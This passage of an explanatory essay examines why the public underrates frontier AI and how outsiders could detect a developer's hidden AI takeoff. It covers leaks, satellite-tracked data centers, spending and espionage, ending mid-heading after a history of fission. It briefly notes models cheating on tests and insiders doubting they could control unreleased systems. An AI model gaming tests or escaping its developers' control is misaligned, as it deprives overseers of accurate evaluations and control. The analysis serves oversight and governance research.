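Few people use the strongest models. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly one in 18. It called the people who run coding agents "a fraction of that fraction" but gave no number. Paid subscriptions are only a rough measure of who has used the best models, since some people get them through an employer and some subscribers never try the strongest settings.

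Many people have no direct experience of chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 American adults conducted in February by the non-partisan Pew Research Center, found that 49% used chatbots and only 16% did so several times a day or more. Two thirds of the non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year. About a third of American adults therefore know chatbots mainly through news, friends and video clips, and don't expect to start using them soon.

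Even regular users may not know which model they are talking to. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, points out that people expect the AI they can speak to aloud to be the smartest one. In April 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, which is consistent with a much older and weaker model. By the formula used earlier for the internal-public gap, a model two years behind would have a time horizon 11 times shorter if horizons double every seven months, and 64 times shorter if they double every four. This comparison is loose because time horizons are measured on software tasks, and few people program by voice.

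A newer model would not necessarily change people's impression of AI, because most people ask questions that an older model could already answer. In the Pew survey, 86% of chatbot users used them to search for information, which Axios calls the same job Google has done for two decades. According to Karpathy, even subscribers paying $200 a month would hardly notice the latest gains when using AI for search, writing and advice.

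A programmer can notice in an afternoon an improvement in AI that most users would never notice. In a hypothetical case where an old model answers 95% of someone's everyday questions correctly and a new one answers 98%, that person would have to ask each model around 600 questions and check every answer to have a good chance of telling them apart. If the old model completes 5% of a set of hard programming tasks and the new one completes 60%, fewer than twenty tasks on each model would be enough.

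### Why silly mistakes count for so much

People often judge an AI system the way they would judge a person. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) calls this human generalization. Someone who sees a model answer college physics questions will expect it to do elementary mathematics, but will not infer anything about its knowledge of Japanese literature. This works well for judging people, because someone who can do the hard part of a subject can nearly always do the easy part.

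AI ability is much more uneven than human ability. Suppose human experts fail a very easy question 1% of the time and novices fail it 30% of the time. If you think a stranger is as likely to be an expert as a novice, one failure should cut your estimate that they are an expert from 50% to about 3%. Now suppose a model capable of expert work fails easy questions 20% of the time, while a weak model fails them 30% of the time. One failure should then cut your estimate that the model is capable from 50% to only 40%. Anyone who judges the model as they would a person will be far too sure that it is weak.

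AI failures also spread more easily than successes. Willison quotes Karpathy contrasting OpenAI's voice mode, which fumbles "the dumbest questions" in Instagram videos, with its best coding model, which can spend an hour reorganizing a large program. Anyone can understand a clip of the voice mode failing, but it takes a programmer to tell whether the reorganized program is any good.

### Progress where few people look

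Karpathy gave two reasons for AI's especially fast progress in technical fields. Programs are much easier to score than prose, which makes it easier to train models to write them. Business customers also pay more for technical work, so AI companies put most of their effort there.

When Americans think of AI, few think first of agents, the systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), 29% of adults named chatbots as the kind of AI that first came to mind, 8% named robots or science fiction, and fewer than 0.5% named agents.

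AI research consists largely of programming, mathematics and experiments, so ordinary users are least likely to see the abilities that would drive a takeoff. This matters more for a hidden takeoff than the other causes of misperception do. If a new model doubled the speed of a company's research but wrote emails no better than the last one, most customers would have no reason to think anything had happened.

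### Do people discount the claims?

People who don't see technical progress for themselves have to rely on reports of it, and some of those reports exaggerate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely read yearly review, does so by accident. Its highlights give the experts' forecast for the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist by 2030 as 80%, but the chapter itself puts the median at 18%. The lower figure must be right, because the same chapter puts the public's forecast at 10% and the gap between the two groups at 8.2 points. Anyone who quoted the highlight overstated the forecast more than fourfold.

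Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says that headlines about AI benchmarks regularly lose the nuance of the full reports. Good Judgment promotes human forecasters, so it has an interest in playing down AI's success at forecasting, but the Stanford example shows that headlines do sometimes lose that nuance.

Polling gives little support to the plausible idea that years of overstatement have taught most people to ignore new claims about AI. In an interview recorded in September 2025, Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told Wiblin that only 21% of American adults thought people were making AI a bigger deal than it really is. Another 36% thought the descriptions were about right, and 36% thought people were making it a smaller deal than it is. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)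 found that 51% thought AI was developing faster than they had expected and 8% thought it was slower. If overstatement had made most people dismissive, more would probably have answered "slower" than "faster".

Disbelief may still matter among the journalists, academics and officials who read company claims closely, since they have seen more of those claims fail. Polls of the general public can't show whether it does. Many people also distrust AI companies without necessarily doubting that their products are powerful. Only 8% of Pew's respondents had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

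### What the polls measure

Most polls about AI don't measure how well people understand it, though reports often use them as evidence of that. YouGov (2026), for instance, tested whether Americans knew what the abbreviation "LLM" (large language model) stands for. Even among daily AI users, only 41% did, but a person could know the term without having any idea what the models can do. A separate YouGov poll of 1,110 adult citizens in July 2026 came closer to measuring understanding by asking how AI's current ability to think compares with a person's.

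| Poll (2026) | Question | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly | Approval of the pace |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | How much have you heard or read about AI? | 48% a lot | Exposure |
| Quinnipiac University, March | How much do you feel you know about AI? | 45% a great deal or a good amount | Confidence in one's own knowledge |
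| Quinnipiac University, March | Is AI developing faster or slower than you expected? | 51% faster, 8% slower | Surprise |
| YouGov, April | What does "LLM" stand for? | 34% correct | Vocabulary |
| YouGov, July | Does AI currently think better or worse than the average person? | 33% better, 29% worse | Belief about ability |

The 63% figure is the easiest to misread. A person who thinks chatbots are useless and are filling the internet with rubbish could say that AI is advancing too quickly, and so could a researcher who expects a takeoff next year. Axios describes a group of "resisters" who understand AI well and want no part of it. Concern rises somewhat with self-rated knowledge. In the Quinnipiac poll, 50% of people who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, but so were 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything.

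YouGov's July question is about current ability, though "think" is vague and there is no agreed right answer. 44% of people rated AI above humans at answering factual questions, and 18% rated it below. Opinion was about evenly split on complex reasoning (33% above, 28% below), and more people rated AI below humans at creativity (37%) than above (25%). Heavy users rated AI higher at all three. They may have learned what AI can do, or they may use it a lot because they already thought highly of it.

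A proper test of public impressions would list specific tasks, ask people whether the best current systems can do each one, and score the answers against real trials. Such surveys are very rare. The Quinnipiac poll offers a crude substitute. It found that 56% of respondents were very or somewhat confident that they could tell a real video from an AI-generated one, and that 28% had shared a video they later learned was AI-generated. The true share of people fooled must be higher, because the 28% leaves out those who never found out. At least for video, many people underestimate what AI can do.

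### Experts have been too slow as well

Forecasts offer a better check, because they can eventually be compared with what happened. A 2022 tournament brought together 169 people, including experts in AI and other fields and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier prediction contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the questions that had resolved by 2025. The table shows the probabilities that the forecasters had given to the AI outcomes that occurred.

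| Result by mid-2025 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So their mistakes about AI did not come from a general habit of underestimating technological progress.

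Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, superforecasters and members of the public. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in the survey of November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

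According to a note below that post, the hard set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, though no single model had solved more than one. With so few problems, GPT-5.2's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The experts' estimates were probably too low, but one result on 15 problems is weak evidence that four years of progress arrived in a few weeks.

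Biosecurity specialists made a similar error about their own field. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), most experts in one study did not expect AI to cross a critical threshold until 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025. These experts were unaware of what AI could already do, as well as wrong about its future.

Forecasters do not always underestimate AI. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, as a group, participants in its survey for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but underestimated AI companies' revenue. People who sign up for such a survey probably follow AI more closely than most economists do.

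### Steady doubling

One explanation for these errors is that people find exponential growth hard to imagine. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, the next seven months will add as much as all previous progress, but people intuitively expect a steadier increase. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends, but this is only weak evidence for the explanation because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

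Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) allows a more direct look. In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year, starting from 1.5 hours. It also forecast when a model would reach eight hours. From the two medians one can work out how fast each group expected the horizon to double, counting to the end of each year named:

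| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Year of 8 hours | Implied doubling time in 2026 | Implied doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 20 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 39 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 93 months |

All three groups expected growth for the rest of 2026 to match METR's long-run trend of a doubling about every seven months. They then expected it to slow abruptly, to nearly eight years per doubling in the public's case. The calculation combines the medians of two separate questions, so it doesn't describe any individual's view. Still, it suggests that people can project an exponential trend a few months ahead but don't believe it will last. They may have good reasons, such as limits on money and chips, or eight hours may feel much further from three than it is.

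The near-term forecasts were already nearly out of date when the survey ended. On 8 May, more than seven months before the deadline, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. If horizons kept doubling every seven months from April's 1.5 hours, a model would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. If they doubled every four months, as they have recently, a model would reach eight hours in early 2027.

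Stanford HAI compares forecasts of AI capability made by the public and by experts on the same panel. The two groups agreed in only 9% of cases, and where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the experts' forecast for 2030 was 25 points above the public's, so the public's forecast was at most 75%. QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had already reached 97.6% on the hardest tier.

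### Where the public may be right, or too generous

The public has good reason to doubt benchmarks, because high scores often don't lead to reliable work. Models have cheated on tests, and changing the harness, the software that runs the model, can triple a score. Someone who wants AI to handle a tax return should judge it on tax returns rather than on a mathematics benchmark. But that person may understand the AI they use accurately and still have a poor idea of what AI is doing inside a research company.

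The public may also have forecast better than the experts on one question in mathematics. According to Stanford HAI, the public gave a higher probability than experts did to AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous questions, by 2030. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that in the panel's early results, the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving one or substantially helping by 2040. If either of the late-2026 claims about the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis, both on the list, holds up, the public's forecast was closer. It may have been a lucky guess by people who didn't know how hard the problems were.

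People sometimes express doubts about AI in surveys but trust it too much in practice. Only 21% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time. Yet in a poll of 1,501 adults in May 2026, Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) found that more than a quarter had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it, though some of those answers were surely trivial. AI's uneven ability can also lead people to trust it too much, because a fluent answer to one question makes them more likely to trust the next. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* shows that a model which beats another on every question can still be less useful if its successes lead people to use it on questions it can't answer. Karpathy's heavy users run the same risk when they see AI at its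 best in programming and expect as much of it in law or medicine.

People who work in AI are also poor judges of how aware the public is of it. Yam told Wiblin that nearly 80% of AI experts thought Americans interacted with AI at least several times a day, while only 27% of Americans said they did. Some of the difference comes from people who use AI without realizing it. But the AI Futures Project's forecasters, who predicted benchmark results well, also overestimated how much AI would matter to the public in 2025. Researchers whose colleagues have all read the latest announcement can easily assume that everyone else has too.

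## The signals by which outsiders can learn of a capability

People who follow AI closely can learn more about its capabilities than the general public by watching for signals, meaning evidence visible outside the developer that a capability exists. Signals differ in how early they appear and in how reliable they would be if a developer tried to hide a takeoff.

| Signal | When it arrives | If the developer wanted secrecy |
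|---|---|---|
| Releases and system cards | Weeks to months after the model works | Stops |
| Benchmarks and outside tests | Usually around release | Stops for unreleased models |
| Published results from unreleased models | Days to months after the result | Stops |
| Leaks and whistleblowers | Unpredictable, often months | Weaker, but may survive |
| Chips, power and buildings | A year or more before the capability | Large sites stay visible, their use does not |
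| Revenue, hiring and spending | Months | Survives in part |
| Espionage | Possibly early | Survives, but only for the spying state |

### Releases, system cards and test scores

A release is the most informative signal, because anyone can then try the model. Developers usually publish a system card with it, describing the tests they ran, the faults they found and the safeguards they added. Both come only at the end of the internal-public gap, and the system card leaves out whatever the developer did not measure or chose not to publish. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* lists other signals that follow a release, including user reports, analysis by researchers, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors, none of which occur while a model stays inside the company.

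Developers have also been disclosing less about the models they do release. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers help to compile, scores companies out of 100 on how much they publish about building and distributing their models. Axios reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, and that Stanford's AI Index concluded that "the most capable models are now the least transparent". The fall may overstate the change, because some of the questions were different in the newer edition and some companies were scored for the first time. The index also can't show how much a company is hiding, since it scores only what companies publish. But when a company's score is low, outsiders have to rely more on other signals.

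An outside test is better evidence than a developer's own if the tester is independent and examines the model that people will use, but either condition can fail. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold* reports that ARC Prize found the released version of OpenAI's o3 weaker on its puzzles than the preview it had tested earlier. It also reports that OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a supposedly independent benchmark, became public only after the company had posted a record score on it. Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives them access. METR got access to Claude Mythos Preview that way, but a developer that wanted secrecy would not offer it.

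### Proofs from models nobody else can use

Mathematical results are the best public evidence about unreleased models, because outsiders can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. These results have also surprised people who follow AI closely. Before OpenAI's Olympiad result in July 2025, prediction markets put the odds of an AI winning gold that year at under 20%, according to The Decoder, though the markets used slightly stricter criteria. The mathematical results of late 2026 were far stronger.

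| Result | Found | Published | State of the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI | 5 September | 8 September | On 20 November, thought correct but not fully vetted |
| 722 manuscripts, OpenAI | During an internal evaluation | 6 October | 3 withdrawn and 14 revised; about 42% of main results in machine-checkable form |
| Riemann hypothesis, an Anthropic mathematician with Claude | 15 November | 20 November | Lean community certified the proof on 21 November |

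OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives unusually exact dates. The company had been training the model since 28 August. On 1 September it set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize Problems, and a group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes result 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The public heard of the result three days after the agents found it, which is a very short awareness lag.

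A Lean check confirms that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file. Hindustan Times explains that people still have to confirm that this statement is the famous problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questioned whether OpenAI's result qualifies, because an outside force acts on the fluid throughout. The doubt looks weak, since one of the official versions of the problem allows a smooth force, and OpenAI says it settled that version. In November, HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* still reported that mathematicians thought that proof correct but had not fully vetted it.

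The Riemann proof was checked much faster. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, released 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof a day later, after running several independent proof checkers. Their certificate covers the classical hypothesis, while Alpöge also claims a more general version. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its prize for the problem, and that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

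How much each result reveals about the model depends on how people got it. Alpöge worked with Claude for six weeks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*, and he chose the approach, so his proof shows what an expert and a model can do together. The Navier–Stokes proof shows what 10,000 agents can do with about 130 billion tokens of output. The October manuscripts are less famous but probably better evidence of the model's own ability. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that one agent answering one prompt produced nearly all of them.

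OpenAI also published how many problems it had tried. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives the number as about 4,000, from which the company drew 372 families of results, or roughly one family for every eleven problems. This ratio only approximates a success rate, since a family can cover several results and OpenAI left out those it thought minor, but it gives useful context to readers who have seen only the list of breakthroughs. An earlier claim was harder to assess because it lacked such detail. In September OpenAI said its model had resolved more than 100 open problems but did not name them, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians complained they could not verify the claim.

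None of these signals would reach outsiders if the company tried to keep a capability secret, because the company decides whether to publish. Alpöge messaged Anthropic's chief executive to ask whether he could announce his proof, and did so five days after finding it, in the week the company listed its shares. If the chief executive had said no, the public might not have learned of the proof.

### Leaks, rumours and whistleblowers

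Leaks can reveal what a company would rather keep private. OpenAI had already announced its mathematics model when Mills reported in November 2026 that insiders thought some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. The report revealed that staff doubted they could control such systems, which a mathematical proof could not have shown.

Rumours travel faster but get the details wrong. On 1 September OpenAI heard that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and it launched its own effort partly for that reason. The company later connected the rumour to Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) dates their breakthrough to 15 August, so the rumour took at most 17 days to reach a competitor. They had solved a related problem about a simpler set of fluid equations, which carries no prize, and OpenAI learned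 this only after finishing its own proof. Although the rumour misidentified the result, it correctly indicated that AI-assisted mathematics had taken a large step.

Whistleblowers have first-hand knowledge and can explain why it matters, so people who design AI treaties count on them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that people working on a forbidden project may fear what they are building, and that the risk of exposure would keep some projects from starting. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes anonymous reporting channels, interviews with researchers and people close to them, and research into better lie detection.

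Those proposals assume that the secret project breaks a rule. A company that automates its own research may not break any, so a worried employee may have no violation to report. Legal protection for employees who come forward also varies by state. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects certain employees, while New York's RAISE Act has no such protection, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*.

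A researcher who did speak out would also have to convince people that she wasn't hyping the model. Logs, internal messages or the model's own output would be more convincing than her word alone, but copying them is far riskier than talking to a reporter. The model's proof of an open problem would be the most convincing evidence, since others could check it without trusting her, though it would show only that the model is good at mathematics. A developer could also make true leaks less credible by encouraging false ones.

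Whether leaks would survive secrecy depends largely on how many people know. Suppose each insider has a 1% chance of talking in any month, independently of the others. With 200 insiders, the number of company staff who know about Agent-2 in *AI 2027*, the chance that at least one talks in a given month is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

With ten insiders it is about 10%. The 1% figure is invented, and people do not decide independently, since one resignation can prompt others. But the comparison shows how much a company would gain by handing most of the work to AI systems.

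### Chips, power and buildings

A data center is an unusual signal because it appears before the capability does. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that sites take between just over one year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Epoch AI, which made the map, finds sites through news reports, satellite images and its own earlier research. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its staff then study the images, building permits and company statements, and use models to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost. Cooling equipment is especially useful for estimating power, because nearly all the power a data center draws becomes heat that must be removed.

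*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings for only 15% of all 20.2 million. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a thorough search would find more. Of the 4.5 million chips without a traced owner, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

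Small sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for reliable detection by satellite at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They conclude that as the computing power needed for dangerous AI shrinks, finding hidden sites will become unworkable sooner than tracking new chips or supervising known sites. Better hardware pushes the same way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the power draw of 100,000 H100s as about 130 megawatts and says that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. If that continues, hardware about five and a half years newer than the H100 could do the same work on 10 megawatts:

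130 / 1.6^5.5 ≈ 10

A state might also generate the power covertly, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers already produce up to a few hundred megawatts.

A state that wants to hide a project has to consider these signals, but a leading AI company doesn't, because its enormous data centers are already public knowledge. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one site in Nebraska has 237 megawatts of power for computing equipment and the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, at a cost of $9 billion. It lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this "speculative", so outsiders can estimate the site's cost more confidently than they can identify the team that uses it.

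The size of a data center does not show what it is used for, because the same chips can do different jobs. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* notes in its definition that companies may use these sites to experiment on, train and deploy models. Suppose a company with a million chips raises the share it uses for its own research from 20% to 60% and uses the rest to serve customers. Its research computing triples without any new chips or buildings, and its sites may draw about as much power as before. An analyst could in principle notice that a company has far more chips than its customers need. But the analyst would have to know how many people use each model and how much computing each answer takes, and the company has the best figures on both.

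Power is also a poor guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI projects that the Omaha site's power will grow by about two thirds by the third quarter of 2028, to 395 megawatts, while its computing capacity grows to about four and a half times its present level. A takeoff driven by software would get more out of the same chips without changing their power use or computing capacity. Satellites therefore give early warning of which companies could run a takeoff, but they give almost no warning that one has started.

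### Money and people

Revenue shows that customers find a product useful, and it is harder to fake than a test score. According to Axios, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $9 billion a year later and $30 billion in April 2026. But revenue figures come out months late and cover only the models a company sells. During a hidden takeoff, a company might move chips from customers to its own research, which could slow sales and lead outsiders to think the company was in trouble.

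Spending might be more revealing. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and American listed companies have to publish quarterly accounts that separate research costs from the cost of serving customers. A large move of computing power into research would probably show up in those accounts, though a quarter or more late and without showing what the research had achieved. Listed companies can't easily suppress this signal, but private companies don't have to publish such accounts.

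Outsiders can learn something about a company's plans from its hiring. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that governments could use financial records to spot covert projects that hire researchers or rent chips. But hiring becomes a weaker signal once research is automated, because a company can explain a shrinking staff as ordinary cost-cutting.

### Espionage

Spies can learn of a capability without the developer's consent. Someone inside the network could read test results and internal messages soon after staff write them, which would reveal the capability earlier and in more detail than any other signal listed here. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, reports an attack on a top American technology company's AI data center in which the attackers stole intellectual property, as TIME's *Every AI Datacenter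 Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* recounts. The account is second-hand and doesn't name the company.

Knowledge gained by espionage usually stays with the government that stole it, so it can inform a rival state while the public, and even the developer's own legislature, remain unaware. Espionage can also mislead, because a target can plant false material and analysts can misread what they have. In May 2025 Mr. Kuiken, a member of the U.S.-China commission that advises Congress, told an audience that he assumed China's best AI was "behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025). That is a sensible precaution, but it shows how little an informed person could say in public about what China had.

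Companies may also learn about each other through the products they sell. Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI says it accessed no specific user data to solve its problem, but could not rule out that de-identified data from their use had helped improve its models.

### Putting signals together

Most signals are weak alone, so an observer has to combine them. The standard tool is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a signal is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an observer starts with odds of 1 to 9, a 10% probability, that a firm's best model is a generation ahead of anything public. A leak then appears with a likelihood ratio of 3, followed by a striking proof with a ratio of 5. If the two are independent,

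odds = (1/9) × 3 × 5 = 15/9

which is a probability of 15/24, or about 63%.

Multiplying the ratios works only if the two signals are independent once we know whether the firm is ahead. If leaks come from 60% of firms that are ahead and 20% of the others, and striking proofs come from 50% and 10%, the ratios are 3 and 5. But a striking proof might lead excited or frightened staff at any firm to call reporters. If, among firms that have published one, leaks come from 90% of those that are ahead and 60% of the rest, a leak after a proof has a ratio of only 1.5. If leaks were equally common in both groups after a proof, a leak would add no evidence.

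| Relation between proof and leak | Combined ratio | Probability that the firm is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 15 | 63% |
| Proof makes a leak more likely | 7.5 | 45% |
| Leak adds nothing | 5 | 36% |

Real signals are often dependent in this way. Mills's article appeared four days after Alpöge announced his proof and cited the proof as a display of what unreleased models can do, so a reader who treated the two as separate evidence would count some of it twice.

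Hearing no leaks is also evidence that a firm is not ahead, but only if leaks would be more likely if it were. With the leak rates above, hearing nothing halves the odds that the firm is ahead, which lowers the probability from 10% to about 5%. Outsiders can conclude less from silence when firms are better at keeping secrets. If leaks come from only 10% of firms that are ahead and 5% of the others, hearing nothing lowers the probability only from 10% to 9.5%.

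### How speed conceals

Numerical estimates of how likely outsiders are to detect a covert AI project are scarce. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, work out the size of site at which detection methods start to fail. So the figure below is an assumption, chosen to show how detection depends on time. If outsiders have a chance p of detecting a takeoff in any month, the chance that they detect it within n months is

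1 − (1 − p)^n

If outsiders have a 10% chance each month of detecting a takeoff, they have a 34% chance of detecting one that lasts four months and a 92% chance of detecting one that lasts 24 months. The company is equally careful in both cases, and the short takeoff is more likely to stay hidden mainly because it ends sooner. To have a 92% chance of detecting the four-month takeoff, outsiders would need a monthly chance of about 47%.

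The 92% is probably too high, because the monthly chance of detection is itself uncertain. Suppose the company's secrecy is equally likely to be perfect or poor, and that poor secrecy gives a 20% chance of detection each month. The average monthly chance is still 10%, but the chance of detection within four months falls slightly, to about 30%, and the chance within 24 months falls to 50%, because waiting does not help if secrecy is perfect. However, a takeoff may become easier to notice as it speeds up, and an accident may expose it, as the Hugging Face attack exposed OpenAI's agents.

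Detection also has to come early enough for a government to respond. If a response takes six months, the government has to detect a 24-month takeoff within the first 18 months. With a 10% chance of detection each month, the probability of doing so is 85%. A four-month takeoff would be over before the government could respond, even if it detected the takeoff on the first day.

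## How governments recognized the military use of fission, 1939 to 1942

A government can know about a capability for years before it acts, and nuclear fission is a well-documented case. Physicists told the US Navy about fission's military possibilities within three months of the discovery, but the United States didn't approve full-scale production of a bomb until almost four years later.

In December 1938 the radiochemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei, and found barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Their former colleague Lise Meitner, a refugee in Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch concluded that the uranium nucleus had split and released a great deal of energy. Frisch called this fission. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr brought the news to New York on 16 January 1939, and experimenters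 confirmed fission that month. Each split nucleus gave off neutrons, which might split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Such a reaction could supply power if controlled and might make a bomb if not. All of this was public, and newspapers discussed the possibility of a bomb throughout 1939.

### The attempt to stop publication

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wanted his colleagues to keep their fission results from German scientists. A few years earlier he had proposed secrecy to physicists in Britain, who found the idea "entirely alien", according to Physics Today (1976). In the spring of 1939 he and other refugee physicists enlisted Bohr's help, and the leading American and British physicists agreed to withhold their papers. Frédéric Joliot, the foremost nuclear physicist in France, refused. Smyth writes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account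 of 1945, that Joliot apparently did so because the *Physical Review*, an American journal, had printed a letter submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Physicists continued to publish freely for about another year.

The plan needed every good laboratory to comply, because one published measurement would make the others' silence pointless. A more formal arrangement worked better. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to advise American journals on which papers to hold back, and Smyth reports that scientists cooperated completely, although nobody could compel them. Around this time physicists at Columbia University withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs few neutrons, which meant that graphite, a cheap form of carbon, could be used to sustain a chain reaction. German physicists gave up on graphite because they relied on a misleading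 measurement of their own.

The secrecy was useful, but it came too late to hide that a bomb was possible, because the facts needed to work that out were already in print.

### Washington's slow year

In March 1939 George Pegram of Columbia telephoned the Navy Department and arranged for the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi to explain fission to its representatives. The navy asked to be kept informed. Szilard then went to Albert Einstein, who signed a letter to President Roosevelt dated 2 August. Einstein (1939) reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He inferred official interest partly because a senior German diplomat's son worked at the Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments.

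Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt, did not get to present the letter until 11 October, after war had begun in Europe. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the Department of Energy's official history, Roosevelt worried about the cost that day, but Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next morning. Roosevelt appointed a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards, with one member each from the army and the navy.

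The committee first met on 21 October. Its report of 1 November mentioned an atomic bomb as a possibility and recommended buying graphite and uranium oxide for experiments. The army and navy provided $6,000 in February 1940. By its next meeting, in April, the committee knew that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was working on uranium. The members generally felt that the American work should go faster, but they recommended nothing definite because they were waiting for a measurement from Columbia. The first substantial contract, for $40,000, began in November 1940, more than a year after Roosevelt agreed to act. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen projects worth about $300,000 in total, while one radar laboratory had a budget of several million dollars.

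Some of this caution was reasonable. Szilard (1939) wrote in *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, a memorandum to Briggs, that nobody could yet forecast with any assurance whether a chain reaction in uranium and graphite would work. The apparatus he described needed about 100 tons of graphite and 10 to 20 tons of uranium oxide. Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939. But such doubt is a reason to run the experiment quickly. In June 1940 a group of advisers estimated that the next experiments would cost about $140,000, which was very little to spend given the danger of finding out too late.

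### What Frisch and Peierls calculated

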